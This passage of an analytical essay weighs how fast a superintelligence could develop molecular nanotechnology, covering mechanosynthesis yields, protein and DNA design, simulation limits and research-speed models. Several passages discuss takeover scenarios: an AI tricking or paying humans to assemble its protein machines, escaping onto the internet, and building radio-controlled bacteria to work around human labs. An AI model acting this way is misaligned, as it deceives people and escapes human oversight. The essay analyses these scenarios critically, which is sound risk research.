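The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials (96%), but it removed the intended atom in only 20 (71%). In the remaining trial, the tool apparently broke, and its next approach stripped a large patch. Operators can sometimes correct a near miss by moving the vacant site to the neighbouring silicon atom.

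### Placing two carbon atoms

The company reported adding carbon in May 2026. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked on a terrace coated with hydrogen, which keeps the silicon from reacting except where someone has removed the coating. They ran the experiment at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. One placement goes like this:

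1. **Prepare the site.** The operator uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on either side of a trough between rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms that each have a bond to spare.
2. **Expose the tool.** Away from the site, a higher voltage knocks the iodine cap off a molecule. The pair of carbon atoms underneath is now highly reactive.
3. **Line up.** The operator centres the molecule on the prepared site, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the automatic height control.
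4. **Approach in steps.** The two sides move together and apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). That is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each attempt the operator takes an image, and stops when its appearance shows that the end of the molecule has changed.
5. **Let the carbon transfer.** In simulations of the successful approach, one carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the two sides separate, the bond between the other carbon atom and the tool's germanium atom breaks. The carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, bridging the trough.
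6. **Check the result.** The operator moves to an unused molecule and takes a close-up image of the site.

For step 5, Cowie and colleagues calculated that it takes 5.200 eV to break the carbon–germanium bond, which holds the carbon to the tool, and 5.139 eV to break the new carbon–silicon bond. Those figures alone slightly favour the carbon staying on the tool. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon, and the team could find this out only by trying.

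Researchers also have to identify what they have made indirectly, by comparing each image with simulated images of possible products and ruling out the alternatives. In *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM*, presented at a conference in June 2026, Rohe explained that most of the usual spectroscopic methods can't detect such small amounts of material. Rohe's team had transferred two carbon-and-hydrogen groups, C₂H and C₂H₂, and identified them partly by using further reactions to turn one product into another.

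The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team put nine of them in an X, 18 carbon atoms in all. They also placed a second pair on top of an existing one, which joined up with it to form a chain of four carbon atoms. Two such chains side by side make an eight-carbon pattern, which takes four placements:

| Placement | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
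| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extending one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extending the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together would often produce the intended reaction, but in this case it usually does. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview on a cryonics website that favours the work, treats the results as substantial support for Drexler on that point. That seems fair for these reactions, though there are still few of them.

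### How far these yields would go

Multiplying the four yields gives 0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70, so someone who starts the eight-carbon pattern and repairs nothing should finish it correctly about 70% of the time.

Longer sequences are much less likely to be completed without a mistake. If each placement succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of n placements without a mistake is pⁿ. At the first step's yield of 184 in 197, the chance for 100 placements is about one in 900. The confidence interval for that yield runs from 89% to 96%. The chance is less than one in 100,000 at the low end and about one in 60 at the high end.

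Now suppose someone wants to build a molecular gear of about 3,500 atoms. At two atoms a time this takes 1,750 placements. For an even chance of making no mistakes, the failure rate q has to satisfy

(1 − q)¹⁷⁵⁰ = ½, so q ≈ 0.693 / 1,750 ≈ 0.04%.

In measurements, the first step failed 6.6% of the time, about 170 times too often. Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, and the measured rate is more than six million times that.

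These sums rest on some generous assumptions. They treat every placement in the gear as if it were as easy as placing the first pair on open silicon, but the yield was lowest where the new carbon had a four-carbon neighbour. With only 32 trials, that difference could be partly chance. One recurring fault in that step may occur because the new carbon bonds to the neighbour. The yields also count only attempts that began on a correctly prepared site. In the 2025 experiments, the tool itself removed the hydrogen, and it hit the right atom in 20 of 28 first attempts and 21 of 24 second attempts. At those rates, only about 62% of two-atom sites would be prepared correctly without correction. Cowie and colleagues used voltage pulses instead, so that figure doesn't apply directly to their work, but a full estimate would have to include preparation.

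The microscope already inspects the site after every step, so assuming that nobody repairs anything is too harsh. If an operator could always undo a failed placement and try again, 1,750 successes would take only about 1,870 attempts. The share of errors that can't be fixed would then matter most. For an even chance of a perfect gear at today's yield, the operator would have to catch and repair about 99.4% of errors. Repairs would have to include removing misplaced carbon and restoring hydrogen that the tool had removed by accident, all before the next layer buried the mistake.

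Another workaround is to make small pieces and throw away the bad ones. With a 70% yield, about 620 attempts at an eight-carbon piece would give enough good ones for 3,500 atoms. But someone would then have to detach the pieces from the silicon and join them, and those steps would also fail some of the time.

### Redesigning the tool

The company's next paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much the yield depends on the surface. The researchers used the same molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Even when the carbon transferred, it could settle in any of three arrangements. Attempts to build a particular structure usually failed after about five steps.

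The team then designed a tool for the opposite job, removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs so that it could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left carbon behind. Blue and colleagues credit the exchange of a single atom. That is probably the main reason, but they also changed the legs, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

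The result at 77 kelvin is especially encouraging because parts wobble more at that temperature than at 4 kelvin. A part of given stiffness wobbles about half as much at 77 kelvin as at room temperature, and about a ninth as much at 4 kelvin. Reaching 77 kelvin also takes only liquid nitrogen, rather than the liquid helium needed for 4 kelvin.

The tool succeeded in all 163 trials, but a tool that failed 1.8% of the time would still do that about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.04% would take roughly 7,500 trials without a failure. The team used the tool to carve an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence. In another case, an operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and they went back and removed it, a simple form of the error correction that longer sequences would need.

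These results make part of titotal's verdict out of date. Within three years of it, researchers were placing carbon at chosen sites, using a cage molecule that holds the carbon by a germanium atom, much like the tool in the old simulations. But they placed it on silicon, and a few carbon atoms bonded to silicon are not yet diamondoid material. Nobody in this line of work has overcome the difficulties Moriarty met on diamond.

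### Proteins and DNA

The biological route has almost the opposite strengths. Cells already mass-produce protein machines, but engineers have had much more trouble designing new ones.

Protein design, the first step of Drexler's 1981 route, has gone well, and AI has made it easier. Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes from scratch for a reaction that takes several steps. The measured structures matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres. A machine also needs parts that move, and most earlier designs were for proteins that hold one shape. Amy Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning–guided design of dynamic proteins*, designed proteins that switch between shapes chosen in advance.

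DNA is easier to design with than protein because its strands pair by simple rules. Researchers use these rules to fold long strands into boxes, flasks and other shapes, a technique called DNA origami. In *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (2018), Enzo Kopperger and colleagues attached a 25-nanometre DNA arm to a DNA platform and swung it between chosen positions within milliseconds. Other examples titotal collected include a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice and a small molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it down elsewhere when the acidity changes.

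None of these devices does what CBN's microscope does. A designed enzyme controls atoms precisely, but only in the kind of reaction it was designed for. The DNA arm can move to many positions, but it places cargo only to within nanometres and doesn't control which bond forms when the cargo arrives. Drexler's proposed molecular printer would need both programmable movement and selective chemistry. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) lists protein design, folded DNA and artificial molecular machines among the foundations that now exist, but still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

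### What is still missing

Speed is the most obvious gap. The yields in the May 2026 paper come from 351 placement attempts. A single device working at the rate in *Nanosystems*, a million operations a second, would perform that many in about a third of a millisecond. CBN's operators have to find a suitable molecule, activate it, line it up and take a new image after every approach. Software could take over much of this work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. Automation would save the operator's time, but the microscope would still need time to scan after each approach.

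Each tool molecule can also be used only once. After it gives up its carbon pair, the operator moves on to another, so building the 3,500-atom gear would take at least 1,750 correctly oriented molecules unless someone finds a way to reload them. *Mechanosynthesis* lists reloading among the unsolved problems, along with parallel operation and independent replication.

Making the probes may be the easier part of working with many at once, since Barrera and colleagues have already etched an array of small silicon pyramids about four micrometres apart. They built that array to inspect the points, however, and an array that did chemistry would have to position each probe separately, at the right site and depth. Even the single probe they use now has to be parallel to the opposite surface to within about two degrees.

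Nobody has used this method to make a three-dimensional part either. The longest carbon chain so far has four atoms, and everything the team has made is still attached to the silicon. A gear or bearing would need many layers of carbon atoms bonded to each other in several directions, and it would have to come off the silicon. Nothing made this way moves or does any work, so there is no machine to test for friction or wear.

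Self-replication is further off still. The present equipment can't make its own tool molecules, probes or microscope. Chemists have to synthesise the molecules, a workshop has to etch the probes, and the microscope is custom-built and operates in an ultra-high vacuum. Biology is far ahead, because a bacterium carrying the gene for a designed protein copies the gene, the protein and all the machinery that makes them. But the bacterium is copying its own machinery, and it still produces only what a cell can make.

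## How much could be worked out by thought and simulation

Nobody yet knows how to make a diamondoid part, reload a tool molecule or build a microscope that copies itself. People would normally find out through laboratory experiments, but a superintelligence might get some of the answers by thinking. In the strongest version of this idea, it would use existing data and simulations to produce a one-shot design, meaning one that works the first time anyone builds it, with no new experiments beforehand.

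### The one-shot claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calculated that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as a human one, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Human hands would seem almost motionless to it. Yudkowsky compared its situation to that of a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. The people in the box would put all their effort into getting faster arms. He thought an AI would do the same, and that molecular nanotechnology was the obvious way to do it.

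Yudkowsky then imagined how the AI might develop molecular nanotechnology. It would design proteins to do particular jobs, have commercial laboratories make them, and pay someone to put them together or trick someone into doing it. The result would be a crude molecular machine that could follow instructions and build a better machine, which would build a better one in turn. He thought this might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold.

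A week leaves the AI almost no room for failure, because the fastest laboratories Yudkowsky mentioned took 72 hours to fill an order, so it could order only twice. But he offered the story as one imaginable route, and warned that every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. He wrote of possible improvements to it, "I do not know. I am not that smart." His main argument was that an AI with 19,500 years of thinking time in that week would find some route, even if this one failed.

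He was much more confident in 2022. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that a powerful enough AI would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities, with a similar protein route as his example. He called this route a lower bound on what such an AI could do, since a smarter mind should be able to find something at least as good. But it is a lower bound only if it would work, and critics doubt that it would work without testing.

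Yudkowsky also cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero could practise so much because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little computation. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could not learn to build nanotechnology this way, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. It would have to rely on abilities learned from other problems, he writes.

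MIRI's 2025 version, in If Anyone Builds It, is milder. MIRI's best guess is that inventing nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase wouldn't have to be very long. It also accepts that a first idea for a very new and complex design will almost certainly run into problems. This claim is much easier to defend than the one-shot claim, which a single unavoidable round of experiments would refute, because it could still be true if dozens of rounds were needed, as long as they were quick.

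### Ways to need fewer experiments

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, MIRI concedes that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. For example, if a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes. The hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. MIRI expects research to speed up more than this, because good thinking can also reduce the number of experiments and the time each one takes.

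Thought can reduce the number of new experiments needed, either by rereading old data, which may already contain the answer, or by designing tests that reveal more. Suppose one of 1,000 parts is faulty. An engineer could test them one at a time, or could number them in binary, which takes ten digits, and build ten test devices. The first device contains every part whose first digit is 1, the second contains every part whose second digit is 1, and so on. The pattern of failures then gives the number of the faulty part. This takes ten tests instead of hundreds, and all ten can run at once. But it works only if exactly one part is faulty and the parts don't interfere with each other.

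An AI could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 will be right about 98% of the time. Repeating the test won't correct an error that all 25 share, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument.

MIRI's last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Its example is GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without a correction from Einstein's theory of relativity. That was easy because there were only two possibilities and the engineers knew both. A nanofactory would involve many uncertainties. Suppose there are 20, and the AI's list of possibilities for each has an independent 95% chance of including the truth. The chance that all 20 lists include it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99%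 per list, it rises to 82%.

MIRI also compares software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because mistakes are easy to fix. Engineers can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they think much harder beforehand and give it flexible instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. This shows that people can build a complicated machine that works the first time, though they do so partly by testing the components on the ground, in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables.

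The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. MIRI notes that it finished two years early on a 15-year schedule, and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, because researchers kept improving their methods. That saved 13% of the time and 10% of the money. A superintelligence would presumably save more, but someone would still have to run the sequencing machines.

### Einstein's data

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is MIRI's main example of how much people can work out by thinking. The theory predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. MIRI says scientists waited eight years for this test, but the wait did not slow progress because careful thinkers could already tell from older evidence that the theory was right.

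Einstein did have good evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, and general relativity accounted for the difference. Physicists had also found that objects made of different materials fall at the same rate, to better than one part in ten million. Any new theory also had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak, which ruled out most alternatives.

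The eight-year span is weaker evidence for what thought alone can do. Einstein completed the theory in late 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before it, he published a prediction for the bending of starlight that was half the correct value. An expedition left to test it in 1914, but the First World War stopped the work. Einstein then found the right value by thinking further, which supports MIRI's argument. But the wrong figure had been in print for four years, and a one-shot design that relied on it would have failed.

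Einstein was looking for one unknown law that applies everywhere, so an accurate measurement of gravity anywhere could help him. A designer of molecular machines already has the necessary laws but needs to know what they imply for particular arrangements of atoms, such as whether a tool will let go of its carbon. More thinking could work this out if the calculations are manageable. The designer also needs facts that the laws don't determine, such as which impurities are in a batch of silicon. Thinking can't supply those, so someone has to measure them or choose a design that works regardless.

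Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a much smarter mind would need much less evidence than people do. He notes that each bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. At that rate, 20 bits would be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. But the bits have to be relevant. In probability theory, evidence changes the odds between hypotheses A and B like this:

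new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If two rival accounts of how a new molecule will behave, A and B, predict all the existing data equally well, then the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B is 1. The odds between A and B therefore stay the same, however cleverly the AI reads the data.

The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that an AI would have to make new molecular machines and measure them, because measurements of other things wouldn't supply the missing data. It compares this to physicists needing accelerators to learn how particles behave at high energies. One commenter compared the argument to someone in the 1500s saying that nobody could ever learn what the Sun is made of, because nobody could go there to take a sample. Astronomers later worked it out from sunlight. The reply rightly shows that indirect evidence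 can reveal a lot, but astronomers could interpret the sunlight only because chemists had already heated the elements in laboratories and recorded the colours of light each one gives off.

### What a computer can calculate

The Schrödinger equation, which governs chemistry, describes how electrons and atomic nuclei behave. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, explains how chemists use it. Nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons and move much more slowly, so a chemist can treat the nuclei as fixed and calculate the energy of the electrons around them. Repeating this for many positions of the nuclei shows how the energy changes with their arrangement. The low points are stable structures, and the height of the energy barrier between two of them determines how fast one turns into the other. Someone designing a tool for mechanosynthesis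 needs to know these barrier heights.

An exact calculation is infeasible for all but the smallest molecules. Electrons repel each other, so the calculation has to include every combination of their positions. With a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and N electrons have 1,000ᴺ combinations. Methane has ten electrons, which gives 10³⁰ numbers to store. Adamantane, the smallest diamond-like cage, has 76 electrons, which gives 10²²⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

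Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which uses the overall density of electrons instead of every combination of their positions. The computation needed for standard DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. Coupled cluster is more accurate, but in the version chemists usually treat as the standard of accuracy, the computation grows as the seventh power. The table shows how many times more computation is needed as the number of atoms rises. The last row is for a method whose computation doubles with every atom added.

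| How the cost grows | From 10 to 20 atoms | From 10 to 100 atoms | From 10 to 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the cube | 8 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| As the seventh power | 128 | 10 million | 10¹⁴ |
| Doubling with each atom | about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹⁸ |

titotal concludes in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that theory will not make experiments unnecessary. Approximations are unavoidable, they become expensive for large systems, and a good simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. titotal was mostly considering the next decade and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself, so the argument applies only indirectly to a superintelligence. The commenter Veedrac objected that the cost of today's best method says little about how hard the problem is in principle. That is a reasonable objection, since a superintelligence might find a better method. But nobody has shown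 that a good enough one exists.

The table also makes simulation look harder than it is. Chan points out that distant parts of a molecule usually have little effect on a given atom, so chemists can often study one region at a time. Suppose a coupled-cluster calculation takes one minute for ten atoms. Drexler's 3,500-atom gear would take more than a trillion years. But if only the 50 atoms around a reaction site matter, the calculation takes 54 days, and a computer a thousand times as powerful would finish it in 78 minutes. So the size of a nanofactory doesn't by itself prevent an AI from simulating the reactions that would build it.

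AI is also improving the approximations. DFT would be exact if chemists knew one particular formula, called the exchange-correlation functional, and for decades they have written substitutes by hand. Luise, Huang and Vogels (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala to approximate it. Skala's error on a standard set of chemistry problems was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, or about 0.12 electronvolts (eV) per molecule, which is lower than that of the best methods of a type that needs more computation. They trained it on highly accurate calculations, not laboratory measurements, and it improves as the training set grows. An AI could therefore make more training data without a laboratory, which is good evidence for MIRI's side.

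But an error of 0.12 eV can still be too large. When CBN's researchers placed carbon on silicon, the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface differed by only about 0.06 eV in their calculations. Errors for similar bonds partly cancel, so the comparison isn't exact, but a designer couldn't safely rely on a difference that small. Reaction rates are also very sensitive to errors in energy. The rate of an ordinary reaction is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT), where E is the energy barrier and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an error of 0.12 eV in E changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 110.

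Simulating movement takes even more computation. Chan gives the example of a drug attaching to a protein. Chemists have to follow the atoms for about 100 nanoseconds, which takes roughly 100 million energy calculations. Finishing in a day leaves less than a millisecond for each one, and DFT is far too slow for that. Chemists instead use faster models trained on the slower calculations. Small errors also matter, because the strength of the attachment is the small difference between two large effects. A stiff machine in a vacuum would be much easier to simulate, since it has no water and its parts hold their shape. The one-shot claim can't start with that easier case, because Yudkowsky's route begins with proteins in water.

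In principle, quantum computers could handle some of the calculations whose difficulty grows exponentially on ordinary computers. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of such an advantage across chemistry in general. It also questioned whether the computation needed for good approximations on ordinary computers grows exponentially for typical molecules. If it doesn't, a superintelligence would gain less from a quantum computer, because ordinary computers could handle more of the calculations.

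An AI may not have a supercomputer to itself either. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* noted that an AI that escaped onto the internet would have limited computing power. It might need nanotechnology to build the computers it wanted to use to design nanotechnology. An AI that ran a large data centre with its owner's approval wouldn't have this problem.

### Choosing designs that are easy to predict

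Engineers don't have to predict everything. In *Radical Abundance*, quoted by another commenter on the post, Drexler says that engineers avoid the unknowns that scientists look for. A plumber can rely on a tap even though nobody can calculate the exact swirls of water in the pipe. Aircraft wings stay on because engineers make them stronger than the calculations require. A superintelligence could likewise build with the few molecules it could predict and ignore the millions of others.

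The same approach can make up for errors in a simulation. Suppose a tool can cause either the intended reaction or one unwanted reaction. In the simplest model, the unwanted one happens exp(−ΔE/k_BT) times as often, where ΔE is the difference between the two energy barriers. Keeping mistakes to one in 10⁸ at room temperature requires a ΔE of at least 0.47 eV. Adding a margin of four times Skala's typical error raises this to about 1 eV. Strong chemical bonds have energies of several electronvolts, so some reactions may well meet this requirement, and the designer can discard the rest.

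This reply is persuasive only for reactions the designer has thought of. A superintelligence would overlook fewer possibilities than people do, but it would have to search a huge number of them with imperfect methods. The stricter it is about which reactions it accepts, the harder it is to find a set that can make every part of the factory.

The critic on LessWrong adds that engineers can usually predict how a part will behave because of earlier experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because the manufacturers have already measured how each chip behaves, but nobody has similar measurements for molecular machines. Drexler's own example of steel supports this, since engineers find the strength of a particular grade by looking it up in a table or pulling a sample until it breaks.

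An AI might make its own catalogue by simulation. One commenter suggested that it would need computationally intensive calculations only for the basic building blocks. After that it could treat each block as a known part, the way circuit designers treat transistors. If there are 50 kinds of block and the AI has a 98% chance of being right about each, the chance that it is right about all 50 is only 36%. Backup designs would help, but they could fail for the same reason as the first design if the error came from a flaw in the simulation method.

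One round of experiments would greatly improve the odds. The AI could have all 50 blocks made and tested at the same time, find the one or two that behave unexpectedly, and redesign them. So even if a design is very unlikely to work the first time, it could be quite likely to work after a few rounds of tests. This is the strongest argument for MIRI's 2025 position, but it assumes that somebody can already make the blocks. That is a fair assumption for many proteins but not for diamondoid parts.

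Thinking can improve a design on paper. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that Drexler's rough sketch of a manipulator arm needed millions of atoms, while a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed only 2,596. Nobody has built either machine, so it is unknown whether the smaller one would work.

### AlphaFold

Protein folding is the best available test of these arguments, because people disagreed about it before anyone knew the answer. Yudkowsky recalls, in a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how proteins fold. He considered this the hardest step in his scenario, and argued only that an AI could do it for proteins chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that was far from superintelligent, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Yudkowsky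 says the critics' reasoning would have ruled this out.

Yudkowsky is right that the sceptics were badly wrong about predicting protein structures. John Kendrew and colleagues produced the first three-dimensional model of a protein in 1958, after more than two decades of work (Harvard Medicine, 2024), whereas AlphaFold 2 can predict a structure in seconds. Anyone who calls a scientific problem too complex for AI should take this seriously. But Yudkowsky has also made wrong predictions. In 1999, as titotal points out, he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

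AlphaFold succeeded by learning patterns from the protein structures that laboratories had measured in the decades since Kendrew's, not by simulating the physics of folding. An older article from NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, explains why few researchers tried simulation. It has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second would take a trillion steps. Mechanosynthesis has no data comparable to those protein structures, only a few hundred recorded placements of carbon on silicon.

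AlphaFold's predictions also need checking. Russ Altman, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that AlphaFold "works most of the time" and that users should check whether the result looks usable. That is excellent for a biologist who wants a starting point, but riskier for someone designing a machine that fails if one of its 50 proteins has the wrong shape. The critic on LessWrong adds that a protein's shape doesn't fully explain what it does. A protein machine has to move, bind to other molecules and release them at the right time.

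AlphaFold therefore supports the case for protein machines much more than the case for diamondoid ones. An AI that designs proteins can draw on a huge number of measurements, and existing methods can make its new designs. For diamondoid parts, it would have to rely on calculated data like Skala's, and it couldn't easily check that data because nobody can yet make most of the parts.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

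Mathematics is unusually well suited to pure thought because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and nobody has to build anything. An AI could therefore become far better than people at proving theorems without being nearly as far ahead in designing molecular machines.

In biology, a lack of data limits what thought can work out sooner. A program can quickly search a DNA database for unfamiliar genes, because the sequences are already recorded, but someone usually has to do experiments to find out what a new enzyme does.

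Designing a nanofactory would be partly like each of these. An AI could check much of the design by calculation, but its methods would have some error, and it would have to get some of the parts made to find out whether the calculations were accurate enough.

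## How long the remaining experiments and construction would take

Epoch AI suggests defining the technology, stating assumptions about the AIs, and then estimating the time. For nanotechnology, it suggests asking how much sooner the technology would arrive with many AIs that match human abilities and work at human speed, and then with AIs a hundred times as fast.

Damon Binder made the only public estimate of this kind that Epoch AI can think of. He designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and estimated that it could double in size within weeks. Solar panels already work, so Binder could concentrate on construction, but an estimate for nanotechnology also has to cover the experiments needed to get a design working.

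Cotra's forecast of a year or two depends heavily on this missing estimate. Epoch AI separates the forecast into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they take over AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then develop nanotechnology within a couple of years, which would be true only if a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back.

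### If only the thinking speeds up

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It works for research projects too. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose people would need 20 years to develop molecular nanotechnology, 12 for thinking and 8 for experiments and construction. In its discussion of nanotechnology, *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, the 12 years of thinking would take about ten and a half hours. The experiments and construction would still take eight years, so the whole programme would be only 2.5 times as fast.

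Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which cuts the programme from 20 years to 9.2. Thinking 10,000 times as fast as people cuts it only to 8. Amodei assumes powerful AI will think 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and at 100 times the programme takes 8.1 years. So people who disagree widely about how fast an AI could think may still predict nearly the same completion date.

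Many copies of an AI working at human speed can divide up independent questions but not a single chain of reasoning, and some of them will duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a standard growth model that allows for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers make the thinking go 100 times as fast, and the programme again takes 8.1 years.

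Faster experiments make much more difference. The table assumes a 20-year human programme and an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people.

| Share of the human programme spent thinking | Experiments and construction at today's speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 years | 17 months | 51 days |
| 60% | 8 years | 10 months | 30 days |
| 90% | 2 years | 74 days | 8 days |

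Both the 20 years and the 60% are assumptions. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing pace. Starting from 60 years instead of 20 would triple every figure in the table.

The law also assumes that the AI would use the same mix of thought and experiment as people do. People choose that mix according to how much time and effort each takes. A chemist who can settle a question with an afternoon's experiment won't spend a month calculating the answer. An AI that can do a month's thinking in under five minutes might well calculate first, and so need fewer experiments.

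Economists' growth models allow for this kind of substitution. Amdahl's law turns out to be one case of the formula that Benjamin Jones uses for research, the harmonic mean (θ = −1), with thinking given a weight of p. Values of θ closer to zero mean that extra thinking can more easily make up for scarce experiments. For the same 20-year programme, with thinking weighted at 60% and running 10,000 times as fast, the formula gives:

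| θ | Speed-up | Length of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (no substitution) | 1 | 20 years |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 2.5 | 8 years |
| −0.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 years |
| −0.2 | 34 | 7 months |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the same formula for labour and capital and calls the ceiling for negative values a hard bottleneck, but the table shows how far away that ceiling can be. Choosing the right row is difficult because nobody has observed a research field where thinking became thousands of times more plentiful while the equipment stayed the same. The post also says that with a fixed stock of equipment, the AI's progress would slow even if every experiment were perfectly designed, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones tend to need more experiments.

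### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Eight years of experiments could mean thousands of separate tests that a bigger laboratory would finish in a month, or a long chain in which each test depends on the one before. The project's minimum length depends only on its serial experiment time, which is the time taken by experiments that must wait for one another's results. If the longest chain has n rounds and each takes time t, the project needs at least n × t, however many other experiments run alongside.

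The time one round of experiment takes varies enormously between fields. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, notes that an AI compiling a program gets detailed error messages in milliseconds, while one that pays a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory waits far longer for the protein. Quinn argues that disagreements about how suddenly AI will transform the world are often really about how quickly an AI can act on the world and sense the result.

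The figures in the table are rough. The three-day figure is the turnaround of the fastest protein laboratories Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, and the three-month figure for a chip comes from geohot's *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). The times for the program and the microscope are assumptions.

| One round | Time per round | 100 rounds in sequence | 1,000 rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
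| Test a change to a program | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | under 2 minutes |
| Carry out and check a microscope operation | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| Order and test a new protein | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| Make a new chip | 3 months | 25 years | 250 years |

AI has advanced fastest in the kind of work described in the first row, so its record there is a poor guide to the other rows. Quinn recalls that some people used to warn that the first general AI might be only seconds away from "grey goo", meaning runaway self-replicating nanotechnology. The AI would have to become able to get nanotechnology right on its first attempt without passing through a stage where it needed trial and error. Quinn adds that philosophers of science have no good measure of how hard one field is compared with another, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

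MIRI argues that the AI would try to shorten the wait for experimental results. Its supplement on experiments, If Anyone Builds It, imagines a civilisation of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann running at 10,000 times our speed. They would soon notice that they spent nearly all their time waiting for results, and would look for ways to wait less. A three-day wait would feel like 82 years to them, so they would have plenty of time to plan the next test. MIRI suggests that an AI might create a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could instruct the bacterium directly instead of relying on slow humans in a laboratory.

  

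Someone would first have to engineer such a bacterium, though, and the rounds of experiments needed to do so would run at the old speed. Cells also take time to grow. Amodei notes that many biological protocols require days or weeks of waiting for cultures or reactions, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years.

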